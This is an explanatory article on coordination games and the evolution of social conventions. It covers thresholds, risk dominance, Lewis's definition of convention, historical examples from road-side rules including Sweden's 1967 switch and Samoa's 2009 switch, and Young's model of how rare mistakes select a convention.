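# Coordination games and the evolution of social norms

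## What a coordination game is and why the majority's choice spreads

A coordination game has two or more stable outcomes, and in each one every player does best by matching the others. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Philosophers, economists and anthropologists use coordination games to explain customs that nobody designed, such as which side of the road to keep to, what to accept as money, and how landlords and tenants split a harvest. More controversially, they also use them to explain practices such as duelling and footbinding.

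The usual first example has two drivers approaching each other on a road without a rule. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, but if one goes right and the other left, they end up in the same lane. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other is about to do. The economist H. Peyton Young, in *The Economics of Convention* (1996), imagines the drivers getting out to negotiate every time this happens. A rule that everyone expects others to follow makes negotiation unnecessary, and it needs little policing. *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, a paper in law and economics, treats driving on the right as the classic self-enforcing norm, because anyone who breaks it runs a higher risk of a crash even if nobody else punishes them.

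### Two equilibria and a threshold

The two outcomes are equally good for the drivers, but this is not true of many customs, and a game with unequal outcomes is more instructive. Suppose two people meet and each chooses A or B. The table gives the payoff to the person choosing the row.

| | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Choose B** | 2 | 3 |

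*Social Norms* (Young 2007) gives an example that fits a table of this shape, in which two commodities compete to become money. The owner of a commodity always gets its value as jewellery, but gets its value in trade only if the other person uses it too. To match the numbers here, let A be a token worth 4 in trade and nothing as jewellery, and let B be a metal worth 2 as jewellery and 1 more in trade.

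A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pattern of choices in which nobody would gain by switching alone. Both people choosing A is an equilibrium, since either would fall from 4 to 2 by switching. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, since a lone switcher would fall from 3 to 0. A mismatched pair is not, because the person who chose B gets 2 and could have had 4 by choosing A. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone. As the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Convention* (1969), everyone in an equilibrium might have been better off if several people had acted differently together.

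When the members of a large population meet at random to play this game, the average payoff to each option depends on *p*, the share who choose A. Someone who chooses A earns 4*p* on average, and someone who chooses B earns 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.6. An option's threshold is the share of the population that must choose it before it becomes the better choice for everyone else, so the threshold for A is 60%. Below that, a person earns more by choosing B, even though everyone would earn 4 if all chose A and only 3 if all chose B.

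In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two terms that describe this split. The all-A equilibrium is payoff-dominant because every player earns more in it than in the all-B equilibrium. The all-B equilibrium is risk-dominant because, when the other player is equally likely to choose A or B, B earns 2.5 on average and A earns 2. In a symmetric two-by-two game, a choice is risk-dominant exactly when its threshold is below 50%, and B's threshold is 40%.

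In the money example, ornamental value matters more to a person's choice than to the group's welfare because it doesn't depend on what others choose. If others are equally likely to choose either commodity, a person gets a commodity's trading value only half the time but always gets its value as jewellery. Young shows that the risk-dominant commodity is therefore the one with the larger sum of trading value plus *twice* the ornamental value, which is 4 for A and 5 for B. The efficient commodity is the one with the larger sum when each value is counted once, which is 4 for A and 3 for B.

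Thresholds can be far higher than 60%. In some of Lewis's tables, a person should play their part in an equilibrium only if they are more than 90% sure that the other person will too, and someone who is 80% sure does better to hedge. In his most extreme example, a millionaire offers to divide a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them first sends in $10. If even one doesn't, the millionaire keeps the money. Everyone paying is an equilibrium that would greatly benefit all the men, but Lewis thinks it will almost certainly never happen.

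To see whether people choose the payoff-dominant option or the risk-dominant one, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and 18 sets of payoffs. The experiments used stag hunts, games named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 treatments. In the two treatments where stag was both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, most subjects chose stag by the eighth round. Results in the other treatments varied widely. Some sessions reached 100% stag even though hare was risk-dominant, and others fell to zero.

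The better predictor was the size of stag's basin of attraction, which Dal Bó and colleagues define as the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still the best reply. For A in the table above, it is 40%. People chose stag more often when the basin was larger, but among treatments with basins between 10% and 50%, the share choosing stag still ranged from 0 to 90%. Part of this variation seems to come from the design of the experiments, since subjects chose stag more often when the same pair could expect to meet more times. Risk aversion does not seem to explain it, because a lottery procedure meant to neutralise attitudes to risk made no difference. People therefore seem to tend towards the risk-dominant choice, but only fairly loosely over a few rounds of play.

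### How imitation moves the shares

The arithmetic so far shows which choice is best for a person, given what others do. Explaining how customs spread also requires a rule for how people change their behaviour. One common rule is payoff-biased imitation, in which people copy others in proportion to how well those others do, so behaviour with above-average payoffs spreads. In the simplest version, the share of people choosing A in the next period is the present share multiplied by A's payoff and divided by the average payoff in the population.

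Two populations that differ only in their starting shares of A can move in opposite directions. In the first, 70% choose A. The A-choosers earn 2.8 each, the B-choosers earn 2.3, and the average is 2.65, so the next share of A is 0.7 × 2.8 ÷ 2.65, or about 74%. It then rises to 79%, 84% and 89%, and passes 99% in the ninth round. The second population starts with an even split. The A-choosers earn 2, the B-choosers earn 2.5, and the average is 2.25, so the next share of A is about 44%. It then falls to 36%, 23%, 9% and 1%.

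"The majority's choice spreads" is thus a slight simplification. A 55% majority for A would shrink, because 55% is below A's threshold. The phrase is exactly right when the two conventions are equally good, as with the drivers, because the threshold is then one half. A teaching script from the Cultural Evolution Society uses that case. Everyone receives a fixed baseline payoff plus a bonus proportional to the share of others who follow the same norm. If everyone copied the behaviour with the highest payoff, the more popular norm would take over the whole population in one step.

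The speeds in these examples are less reliable than the directions. If we add 10 to every payoff in the table, as if everyone had a steady income from elsewhere, the population at 70% moves only to about 71%, but the threshold stays at 60%.

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation behind this rule, the replicator dynamics, in biology in 1978, and social scientists later adopted it. In biology, payoffs are reproductive fitness, so animals that do well leave more offspring, which inherit their behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Convention* (2007), critics including Young doubt that the equation suits humans, who act on beliefs and desires, while its defenders derive it from the way people imitate what seems popular or successful. This disagreement matters less than one might expect in a two-option game. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social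 Norms*, prefers a model in which people usually choose the best reply to what they have seen of others' behaviour. If they see a fair sample of the population, they will also move towards A above 60% and away from it below.

In a cultural model, "selection favours A" means that people who do A are copied at a higher rate than people who do B, so A's share grows. In a genetic model, it means that carriers of A leave more surviving descendants. Neither meaning implies that A is better for the group. In the population that began at an even split, for example, selection favoured B throughout, and everyone ended with a payoff of 3 when 4 was possible.

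Once a population has settled on an equilibrium, a few deviants can't dislodge it because they earn less than everyone else. If 99% choose A, the remaining 1% earn 2.01 while the majority earn 3.96. If 99% choose B, the few who try A earn 0.04 while the majority earn 2.99. These few do worst, even though A is the better convention, because they earn a payoff only when they meet each other, which happens one time in a hundred in a population that mixes at random. The economist Robert Sugden includes this resistance to invasion in his definition of a convention. Enough mistakes can still push a population past the threshold, and Young's 1993 model identifies the convention that such a population plays almost all the time in the long run. Theorists call that convention stochastically stable.

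### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition

David Hume described the idea behind coordination games in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Two men rowing a boat pull their oars in rhythm by a convention, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Each adjusts to the stroke he expects from the other. Hume thought that respect for property, the use of gold and silver as money, and language had developed in the same way, slowly and through experience of what happens when people fail to conform. Young reads the passage as anticipating the modern theory's claims that norms are equilibria of repeated games, that people arrive at them by learning, and that much of social order rests on them.

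The absence of promises matters especially for language, because people could not have agreed on the meanings of their first words without already having words. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea of such an agreement in 1921 by imagining "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow.

Lewis wrote *Convention* partly to answer this puzzle, using Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. His 1969 definition concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if the following things hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

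1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that any one person conform, provided that all the others do.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, about which everyone would have had the same preference if the others had been following it.

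Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow some exceptions. The fourth condition is stricter than equilibrium because it covers other people's conduct as well as one's own. Both equilibria of the A/B game meet it. Departing from all-A lowers one's own payoff by 2 and the partner's by 4, while departing from all-B lowers them by 3 and 1 respectively. If party guests want to dress like the majority but also enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at, uniform dress is still an equilibrium, but it fails the fourth condition, so Lewis does not call it a convention.

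The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, meaning that something else would also have worked. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, and keeps arbitrariness as part of the definition. An arbitrary convention can be worse than the alternative. Lewis counts it as a convention if Rousseau's hunters always split up and catch rabbits, although they would all eat better by hunting stag. Seumas Miller objects that a rabbit hunter has no reason to care whether the others hunt rabbits too. The objection has some force against the usual stag-hunt payoffs, where hunting rabbits earns the same whatever the others do. It does not apply to the A/B game, where a B-chooser earns 3 with another B-chooser and only 2 with an A-chooser.

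A law requiring a practice doesn't make it any less a convention. The highway patrol fines Americans who drive on the left, but Lewis is sure that he would drive on the left if he expected everyone else to, even if the patrol would fine him. The fine changes the payoffs slightly, but everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both still equilibria.

The definition of a convention doesn't explain how one starts. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York without having arranged it, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Lewis built on this, arguing that people first choose an option because it stands out or by luck, and that precedent then makes it stand out more. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents soon settled on the rule that the original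 caller rings back, though the rule could have been that the other person does, or the older of the two. Brian Skyrms argues that chance differences in starting behaviour are enough to start a convention, as in the 70% and 50% populations above. Sugden replies that learners still need a shared sense of which past patterns are likely to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody yet fully understands how people manage this.

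A convention is an equilibrium that a population plays and expects, when another equilibrium could also have sustained itself. Suppose two people must agree on how to split a dollar or get nothing. A split of 43 cents and 57 cents is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by asking for more, but Young observes that it is only a private arrangement between those two. Fifty-fifty is a convention because people in general do it and expect it.

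### Are conventions and social norms different things?

A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a collision, whereas someone who pushes to the front of a queue gets served sooner and risks only the anger of the people in it. Several writers treat these as different kinds of rule. Young names Sugden, the sociologist James Coleman and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri among those who reserve the word "convention" for self-enforcing rules and "norm" for rules that people back with sanctions.

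Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms by what people need to believe. According to the outline of her *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, both rest on conditional preferences, meaning that people prefer to conform provided they have certain expectations about others. For a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, it can be enough to expect that others will conform. A social norm also involves expectations about other people's attitudes, including what they approve of and what they will hold against a violator.

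Young rejects the division because he finds too many gradations between the two for the line to be useful. In the 2015 survey he uses "social norm" for everything from table manners to moral duty. He defines norms as patterns of behaviour that people want to follow when they expect others to follow them. They may want to coordinate, fear disapproval, or have absorbed the rule so thoroughly that they would feel ashamed to break it even with nobody watching, and people often have several of these motives at once. Someone who eats peas with their fingers harms no one, but can lose future dealings with the others at the table, who may wonder what other rules that person ignores.

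Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor challenge the division from the other side, objecting that Lewis left the "ought" out of conventions. People feel that a guest *should* send a thank-you note, even in circles where few guests still do. Lewis answered that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, and others will reproach them for it. Gilbert agrees that conventions tend to become norms, but replies that this does not make the "ought" part of what a convention is.

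Young's broad usage is probably better for explaining how customs spread and persist, since the group's behaviour affects the individual's choice in the same way whatever the motive. Bicchieri's distinction matters more when somebody wants to change a custom. To switch sides of the road, drivers need only good evidence that everyone else will switch on the same day, whereas a man thinking of refusing a duel also needs to know what people will think of him.

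### How punishment turns a cooperation problem into a coordination game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation where self-interest works against cooperation. If two people both cooperate, they earn 3 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. If both defect, they earn 1 each. Each person earns more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. This is not a coordination game, because nobody gains by matching a cooperator.

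Now let cooperators fine any defector they meet, and set the fine at 3.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Each player now earns more by matching the other's choice, so the dilemma has become a coordination game. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3*p* and defectors earn 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Cooperating therefore earns more once over half the population cooperates. A fine of less than 2 leaves the dilemma as it was, and a fine of 4 lowers the threshold to one third. Repeated interaction can have a similar effect without fines. Dal Bó and colleagues note that a suitably simplified version of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt.

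All this assumes that fining costs nothing. If each fine costs the person who imposes it 1, the threshold for cooperation rises from a half to two thirds. People are also tempted to cooperate but leave the fining to others, and if enough do so, defecting becomes worthwhile again. Experiments suggest that people sometimes punish offences that did not affect them, even when doing so leaves them considerably worse off, though Young reports that researchers still argue about why.

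Social punishment can sustain a practice whether or not it does any good. In a simple example, each follower of a practice loses 1 and no one benefits, but a person who refuses it loses 3, in standing or in marriage prospects, on meeting a follower. Following is the better choice once more than a third of the population follow. Once everyone follows, each person loses 1, but anyone who stops alone loses 3. Young lists duelling, blood feuds and footbinding among the dysfunctional norms that social punishment has kept in place.

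## Which side of the road to drive on: Europe, Sweden and Samoa

In his 1996 paper, Young uses the history of driving in Europe to illustrate how a convention can build up from many precedents. At first the custom could differ between towns or provinces. As traffic grew and people travelled further, local customs merged into regional and then national ones, and governments wrote them into law.

Quiet roads may not need a rule. Eric Poehler, who studied the wear on kerbstones in Pompeii, concluded that carts kept to the middle when they could, and to the right when there was enough traffic to need two lanes. Some early regulations covered a single busy spot. In 1669 London's aldermen ordered that a man stand on London Bridge to keep carts going each way on separate sides, and an Act of 1756 required carriages leaving London to use the east side, which was their left. Some local differences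 lasted into the twentieth century. Rotterdam had no fixed rule until 1917, although the rest of the Netherlands kept right. According to IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, Austria and Italy each had different rules in different areas for a time in the 1920s and 1930s.

It is unsettled which side of the road the French kept to before 1789, and what part the Revolution played in changing it. Popular accounts tend to look for one dramatic cause. In the television station KTVZ's version, French carriages kept left and pedestrians right until Robespierre's government put everyone on the right to end the class distinction, and Napoleon's armies then carried the rule across Europe. But AARoads Wiki's *Left- and right-hand traffic* reports that scholars looking for documents to support the Napoleon story had found none by 1999. Edward Planta wrote in 1827, well after Napoleon's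 fall, that Paris coachmen had "no established rule" about sides. The economist John Kay, in *Why the world is not on Britain’s side*, holds that the French kept right even before the Revolution, whereas Piatecki argues that people originally kept left and that changes in transport technology moved them to the right.

Another story is that right-handed riders kept left so that their sword arm faced anyone coming the other way. Kay calls this implausible. A further problem, suggested by American history, is that right-handedness can explain keeping to either side, depending on the weapon. *On The Right Side of the Road* (Weingroff, 2023), a history for the US Federal Highway Administration, describes armed travellers in colonial America who kept right because they carried their guns in the crook of the left arm and wanted to be ready for a dangerous stranger.

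The design of vehicles is a more promising explanation. Drivers of large American freight wagons rode the left rear horse or walked on the left of the team, which kept the right hand free for the whip. They kept right so they could watch the gap when another wagon passed. According to Baldwin in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, coachmen on a raised seat kept left. Pennsylvania required travel on the right on one turnpike in 1792, and in 1804 New York became the first state to require it on all public highways. Even so, the road historian M. G. Lay, whom Weingroff quotes, found no technical reason to prefer either side in general.

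### Forty cars without a rule

Old documents rarely show how a custom began, but a simulation can at least show whether drivers could arrive at one by themselves. *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2003) simulates 40 cars on a ring with two lanes and 100 zones. Half drive clockwise and half anticlockwise. They start in random places and take turns to move forward one zone, choosing left or right each time, and nothing in the model favours either side. If a car moves into an occupied place, both drivers die and two new drivers with random characteristics replace them.

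Each driver takes four things into account:

- the side that cars going the same way are using, over the next 10 zones
- the side that oncoming cars are using, over the same distance
- whether there is a car immediately ahead in either lane
- the driver's own habit.

Drivers differ in how much they care about each of the four considerations. The model adds these up, counting those for left as positive and those for right as negative, and the driver chooses left if the total is above zero. With a small probability, the driver does the opposite by mistake.

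Habit is a number between −1 and 1 that starts at zero. A move on the left raises it by 1/(*K* + *n*), where *n* is the number of moves the driver has made, including the current one, and *K* is a constant of about 10. A move on the right lowers it by the same amount. The first move counts for 1/11 and the hundredth for 1/110. A new driver who stayed on one side would reach the strongest possible habit in 19 moves.

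Hodgson and Knudsen measured convergence as the share of all moves made on the more popular side, so 50% means no convention and 100% means everyone used one side throughout. The table shows averages over 200 runs of 20,000 moves. The weights on the other three considerations are the ones that worked best without habit, and in the right-hand column the weight on habit is about the average of those three.

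| Chance of a mistake on each move | Convergence without habit | Convergence with habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 98% |
| 1% | 59% | 95% |
| 2% | 58% | 90% |

Habit also reduced deaths in these runs. With a 2% chance of mistakes, average deaths fell from about 2.5 to 1.5 each time all 40 cars moved.

Habit helps less when drivers can see farther. In longer runs, drivers who could see 10 zones ahead reached 56% without habit and 88% with it, but drivers who could see at least 30 zones reached 98% without habit. Habit may help because a driver's past moves were partly responses to traffic that is now out of sight, so they preserve some information about it. Remembering only the last three positions helped less.

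Several things could stop a convention from forming. Drivers who couldn't see ahead at all stayed near 50%, and habit raised this only to 53% while making crashes much more common. When mistakes caused crashes, the new drivers who arrived had no habits and were often badly suited to the road, so they caused more crashes. This could destroy even an established convention. Skilful driving could also prevent a convention from forming. In one run without mistakes, 18 of the 40 cars kept to the opposite side from the rest and swerved around oncoming traffic. After the first few moves nobody crashed, so no new drivers arrived and the split became permanent.

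In the simulation, habit produced a convention only in combination with crashes, which removed drivers whose fixed characteristics were poorly suited to the ring. Real drivers learn mostly from other people and from near misses, so the simulation is better evidence that a convention *can* form without an authority than that Europe's conventions formed this way.

### Why neighbours end up on the same side

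Two neighbouring places can keep to different sides indefinitely if few people travel between them. Suppose a province of 1 million drivers keeps left and its neighbour, with 3 million, keeps right. Suppose also that a share *m* of each driver's encounters are with drivers drawn at random from both provinces combined, and the rest are with drivers from home. A driver in the small province then meets right-keepers in a share 0.75*m* of encounters. Once *m* is above two thirds, this share exceeds one half, and the driver does better to keep right. A driver in the large province meets left-keepers in a share of only 0.25*m*, which never reaches one half. More travel can therefore make the small province switch to the large one's side, but not the reverse.

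In practice drivers change sides at the border, so a mismatch causes mistakes, delays and unsuitable vehicles more than constant collisions. Governments can also act well before anyone would gain by switching alone. But the predicted direction of change seems right. Kay observes that the side used by the larger and more powerful area tends to prevail, citing Canada. British Columbia and the Maritime provinces drove on the left while the centre drove on the right. Road-building across the country made the difference untenable, and in the early 1920s those provinces moved to the right one after another.

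Former colonies have also tended to match their neighbours. France's colonies usually drove on the right and Britain's on the left, but National Geographic's *The Right (and Left) Stuff* notes that many switched after independence. Britain's former colonies in West Africa moved to the right because most of the surrounding territories had been under French rule. Because Mozambique bordered British colonies, it stayed on the left when Portugal, its ruler, moved to the right in the late 1920s.

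In 1919, 104 of the world's territories drove on the left and 104 on the right. By 1986, 34 of those on the left had switched to the right. Military occupation, rather than traffic, explains some changes. German forces in the Channel Islands and Argentine forces in the Falklands imposed driving on the right, and the islanders went back to the left after their liberation.

### Sweden, 3 September 1967

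By the 1960s Sweden was the only country on the European mainland that still drove on the left. It bordered Norway and Finland, which both drove on the right. Baldwin, a US transport official who saw the change in Stockholm, reports that 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish frontier in 1955 and that planners expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings. The planners assumed the difference in rules was the cause.

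Swedish cars were another reason to change. More than 90% had the steering wheel on the left, as in countries that drive on the right, so Swedish drivers sat beside the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when they wanted to overtake. According to Popular Science, this caused many head-on collisions.

Driving on the right is a better convention because it gives drivers a better view, but this hardly helps a driver who switches alone. Suppose passing safely is worth 10 to each driver if both keep left and 11 if both keep right, and a mismatch is worth nothing. Keeping right is then the better choice only if more than 10/21 of the other drivers, or about 48%, do so. A determined minority can sometimes overturn a custom by going first, but drivers who switched first would be heading into oncoming traffic, so the change needed someone who could move everyone on the same morning.

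In a non-binding referendum in 1955, 83% of Swedish voters chose to stay on the left, after a campaign in which opponents of the change warned of enormous costs and a bloodbath on the roads. The result is weak evidence that driving on the left was better in itself, because voters were also weighing the expense and feared dangers of switching. Parliament approved the change anyway in May 1963, by almost six to one, with encouragement from the Council of Europe and the Nordic Council. A poll nearly two months after the switch found 57% in favour and 20% against, though Baldwin wonders whether people were just accepting the inevitable.

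Waiting had made the change more expensive. Officials had put its cost at about $3.2 million in 1943 and $43 million in 1959, and the estimate for 1967 was $120 million. Slightly more than half of that paid for converting buses, trams and other vehicles. Most cars needed only new headlamps, but the buses had their doors on the wrong side. About 40% paid for work on roads and traffic controls, including some 220,000 new or replacement signs. Workers painted the new road markings in white before the change, and drivers were to obey the old yellow lines until the day of the change and the white ones from then on.

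The government also had to convince each driver that all the others would move. It put reminders on milk cartons, and a song about keeping right reached number five in the Swedish charts, according to the blog Viewpoint Vancouver (2018). But it did not let people practise beforehand. In simulator tests, drivers who switched from left to right and back again made more mistakes than drivers who had only driven on the left.

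On the day, a Sunday, the authorities banned non-essential traffic from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. in most of the country, and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. Any vehicle still on the road had to stop at 4:50, cross carefully to the right and wait there until 5:00. Speed limits fell to 40 kilometres an hour in towns, and to 60 on ordinary rural roads for the first two days. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at busy crossings.

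The feared rise in road deaths did not happen. On the first Monday, police recorded 125 traffic accidents, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Baldwin found that over the first two months, fatal accidents were far below average for the time of year, while total accidents were about average. Injuries to cyclists and moped riders were above average in the first few weeks. Viewpoint Vancouver reports that deaths fell by nearly 18% and injuries by 11%, but Baldwin's account is more useful because it separates the types of accident and states the period covered.

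Motor insurance claims fell after the switch but returned to normal within about six weeks, and by 1969 accident rates were back at their earlier levels. Unusual caution and lower speed limits probably explain much of the drop, and the authorities had raised some of those limits by the end of October. Traffic was also slightly lighter in the first weeks, but Baldwin thought the difference was too small to explain the drop. If the better view when overtaking made the roads safer in the long run, the effect was too small to show in the overall rates. Swedish officials suspected that drivers who could see better also overtook faster, which may have offset some of the benefit.

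Habits changed more slowly than the rule. A survey found that the average driver had lapsed into left-hand driving at least once since the switch. About twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first when they stepped off the kerb. One Swedish psychologist predicted that some people would remain at risk of reacting in the old way until 2020. In Hodgson and Knudsen's simulation, habit helped drivers settle on a side, but in Sweden it was the main obstacle the new signs and publicity had to overcome.

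### Samoa, 7 September 2009

Samoa switched the other way, from the right to the left. In *Assessing the likely road safety implications of the Samoan road switch*, McTiernan and Hillier (2010) call Samoa the first country to change sides in over 40 years, although Myanmar had done so in 1970 and Sudan in 1973. The government wanted access to cheaper and better second-hand cars from countries that drive on the left, such as Australia and New Zealand. Many Samoans also live in one of those two countries for a time and get used to driving on the left, as most of Samoa's neighbours did. Samoa is an island country, so traffic across a land border was not a factor.

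Sweden switched sides to suit the cars it already had, while Samoa did so with future car purchases in mind. Both changes could be sensible, because the advantage of driving on a particular side depends almost entirely on the vehicles people use and the side other drivers are on. But a switch that suits later buyers can hurt existing owners even if the country gains overall, because a car built for driving on the right is less convenient once everyone drives on the left.

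The government's 2007 announcement was controversial, and a pressure group challenged the plan in court. The Supreme Court heard the case in August 2009, weeks before the switch, and ruled for the government.

To make the first days safer, the government lowered speed limits, declared a two-day public holiday and banned the sale of alcohol for three days. It had also commissioned ARRB Group, an Australian road research organisation, to review its preparations independently, and the reviewers gave expert evidence at the hearing. McTiernan and Hillier describe how they assessed the likely risks, not what happened to accidents afterwards. Sweden's experience suggests that measuring the effect on accidents would require at least two years of data, since a count from the first few weeks would mostly reflect how carefully people were driving.

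## Young's model of 1993: how rare mistakes select a convention

Sweden and Samoa switched sides of the road on days their governments chose. Most conventions aren't set by a government, and once everyone follows one, nobody gains by being the first to abandon it. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) showed how a population could still move from one convention to another without any plan, and how to work out which one it would follow most of the time. The people in his model need only some idea of what others have done recently, not the common knowledge that Lewis included in his definition.

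### Adaptive play

Young calls the learning process adaptive play. A two-person game repeats many times, and each round goes as follows:

1. Chance picks one person for each role in the game, such as a buyer and a seller, from a large population.
2. Each of them looks at a random sample of *k* games from the last *m*, and notes what people in the other role did.
3. Each expects the other to behave like the people in the sample, and picks whichever option would then pay more on average. If both would pay the same, either choice is possible.
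4. With a small probability, ε, a person makes a mistake and picks the wrong option.
5. The new game joins the record and the oldest one drops out.

Suppose buyers and sellers play the A/B game from the money example, and each sample holds ten games. A's threshold is 60%, so a buyer who sees seven sellers choosing A and three choosing B picks A, while a buyer who sees five of each picks B. Two buyers on the same day may therefore choose differently because their samples contain different games.

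In his 2015 survey, Young says the mistakes can stand for inattention, experiments, odd beliefs, or changes in payoffs that an observer can't see. Nobody in the model looks ahead or tries to steer the others. Young thinks this is reasonable for large groups, where one person's conduct hardly affects the whole. In a village or a small profession, a respected person might lead the others to a new norm, but Young points out that such people also have a lot to lose if the attempt fails.

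### Play without mistakes

If nobody ever makes a mistake, a convention is permanent. After *m* games in which everyone chose A, every possible sample contains only A, so everyone goes on choosing it. Play reaches a convention from any starting point if people see a small enough part of the record. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, summarises Young's condition as sampling that is "sufficiently incomplete". The result holds for coordination games and for a wider class of games in which people cannot get stuck in a cycle of best replies.

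In a game with two options, play settles sooner or later if each sample covers no more than half the record. Suppose the record holds 20 games and each person samples ten. By chance, everyone may sample the same ten old games for ten rounds in a row. The buyers can then all choose one option and the sellers all choose one, though not necessarily the same one. If both groups chose A, later players may sample only those ten new games and keep choosing A until the record contains nothing else. If the buyers chose A and the sellers B, the next buyers may sample the new games, see that the sellers chose only B, and switch to it. Meanwhile, the next sellers may sample the old games and stay with B. As the old games drop out of the record, the buyers' new choices of B replace them in the sellers' samples, so the sellers have even more reason to stay. Such a sequence of coincidences is unlikely in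 any given stretch of play, but its probability never falls to zero, so it eventually happens.

Players can do worse when they see the whole record of past games than when they see only part of it. Bokrantz gives the example of a game where exactly one of two people should give way. The one who gives way gets 1, the other gets √2, and both get nothing if they make the same choice. The √2 rules out ties. Suppose that in every game on record the two players made the same choice as each other, and everyone now sees the whole record. The next two players see identical evidence, so they also make the same choice, and this repeats forever. With partial samples, two players can see different evidence, and sooner or later one gives way while the other doesn't.

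Without mistakes, the convention a population ends up with depends on where it started and on luck. The lecture chapter *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011) gives an example in which players choose between left and right, which are equally good, and the record holds only two games. If both players went left in the older game and right in the newer one, right has an 80% chance of becoming permanent. Right has the advantage because the older game drops out of the record first.

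### Counting mistakes

Once people make mistakes, no convention lasts forever, because a long enough run of mistakes will overturn it and a run of any length has some probability, however small. When the players in the lecture chapter's example choose at random 10% of the time, the record contains only left about 40% of the time, only right another 40%, and a mix of the two the rest of the time. Neither side has an advantage in this example because the two conventions are equally good and equally easy to leave.

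The A/B game is different. Suppose everyone starts out choosing A, and then a few buyers choose B by mistake. A seller whose sample contains one mistake expects 3.6 from A and 2.1 from B, so keeps choosing A. With three mistakes, A still has the higher expected payoff, 2.8 to 2.3. With four, the expected payoff is 2.4 for both, so the seller may choose B deliberately. Other sellers may do the same, buyers then start to see sellers choosing B, and the whole population can switch to B without another mistake.

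If everyone starts by choosing B, it takes six mistaken choices of A to make A the better reply, because B is still better against an even split of five and five. Leaving A therefore takes at least four mistakes, and leaving B takes at least six. In both cases, people in the same role must make the mistakes, close enough together for a single sample to contain them all.

If each mistake has probability ε, the probability of four mistakes is proportional to ε⁴, and that of six is proportional to ε⁶. The table shows how this affects the odds.

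| Chance of a mistake | Four mistakes | Six mistakes | Leaving A is likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 quintillion | 1 million |

These figures leave out a constant that depends on how many ways the mistakes can be arranged in the record and appear together in one sample. The constant may matter at an error rate of 10%. But the advantage of B grows as 1/ε², which eventually outweighs any constant, so the share of time the population spends in B approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. B is therefore stochastically stable, even though everyone would earn more in A.

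The number of mistakes needed to dislodge a convention depends on what a lone deviator would lose. Ille gives the general formula in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* (2015). The only player to abandon A loses 2, and the only player to abandon B loses 3, so A's share of the total loss is 2/5 and B's is 3/5. Mistakes must fill the same shares of a sample to dislodge each convention. In samples of 100, that would be 40 mistakes for A and 60 for B, and B's advantage would be on the order of 1/ε²⁰.

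When samples are very small, both conventions can take the same number of mistakes to leave. A person who has heard of only three games chooses the option that appears in at least two of them, so leaving either convention takes two mistakes and neither prevails. How people break ties matters less. If people with samples of ten always kept to the established convention when the options were equally good, the number of mistakes needed would rise to five for one convention and seven for the other, which are still two apart.

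### Trees of least resistance

With more than two conventions, which one prevails depends on both how hard each is to leave and how easily a population gets back to it, so the hardest one to leave does not always prevail. Young's general method accounts for both. Suppose there are three conventions, X, Y and Z, and the fewest mistakes needed to get from one to another are the invented numbers in this table.

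| | To X | To Y | To Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From X** | – | 1 | 9 |
| **From Y** | 4 | – | 9 |
| **From Z** | 5 | 6 | – |

A tree for Y has one arrow out of X and one out of Z, drawn so that following the arrows always leads to Y. An arrow's resistance is the number of mistakes it requires. Of the three possible trees for Y, the one with the lowest total resistance goes from Z to X and then from X to Y, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6. The lowest total for X is 4 + 5 = 9, with arrows directly from Y and Z to X. The lowest total for Z is 1 + 9 = 10, with arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z. Y has the lowest total of the three, so Y is stochastically stable.

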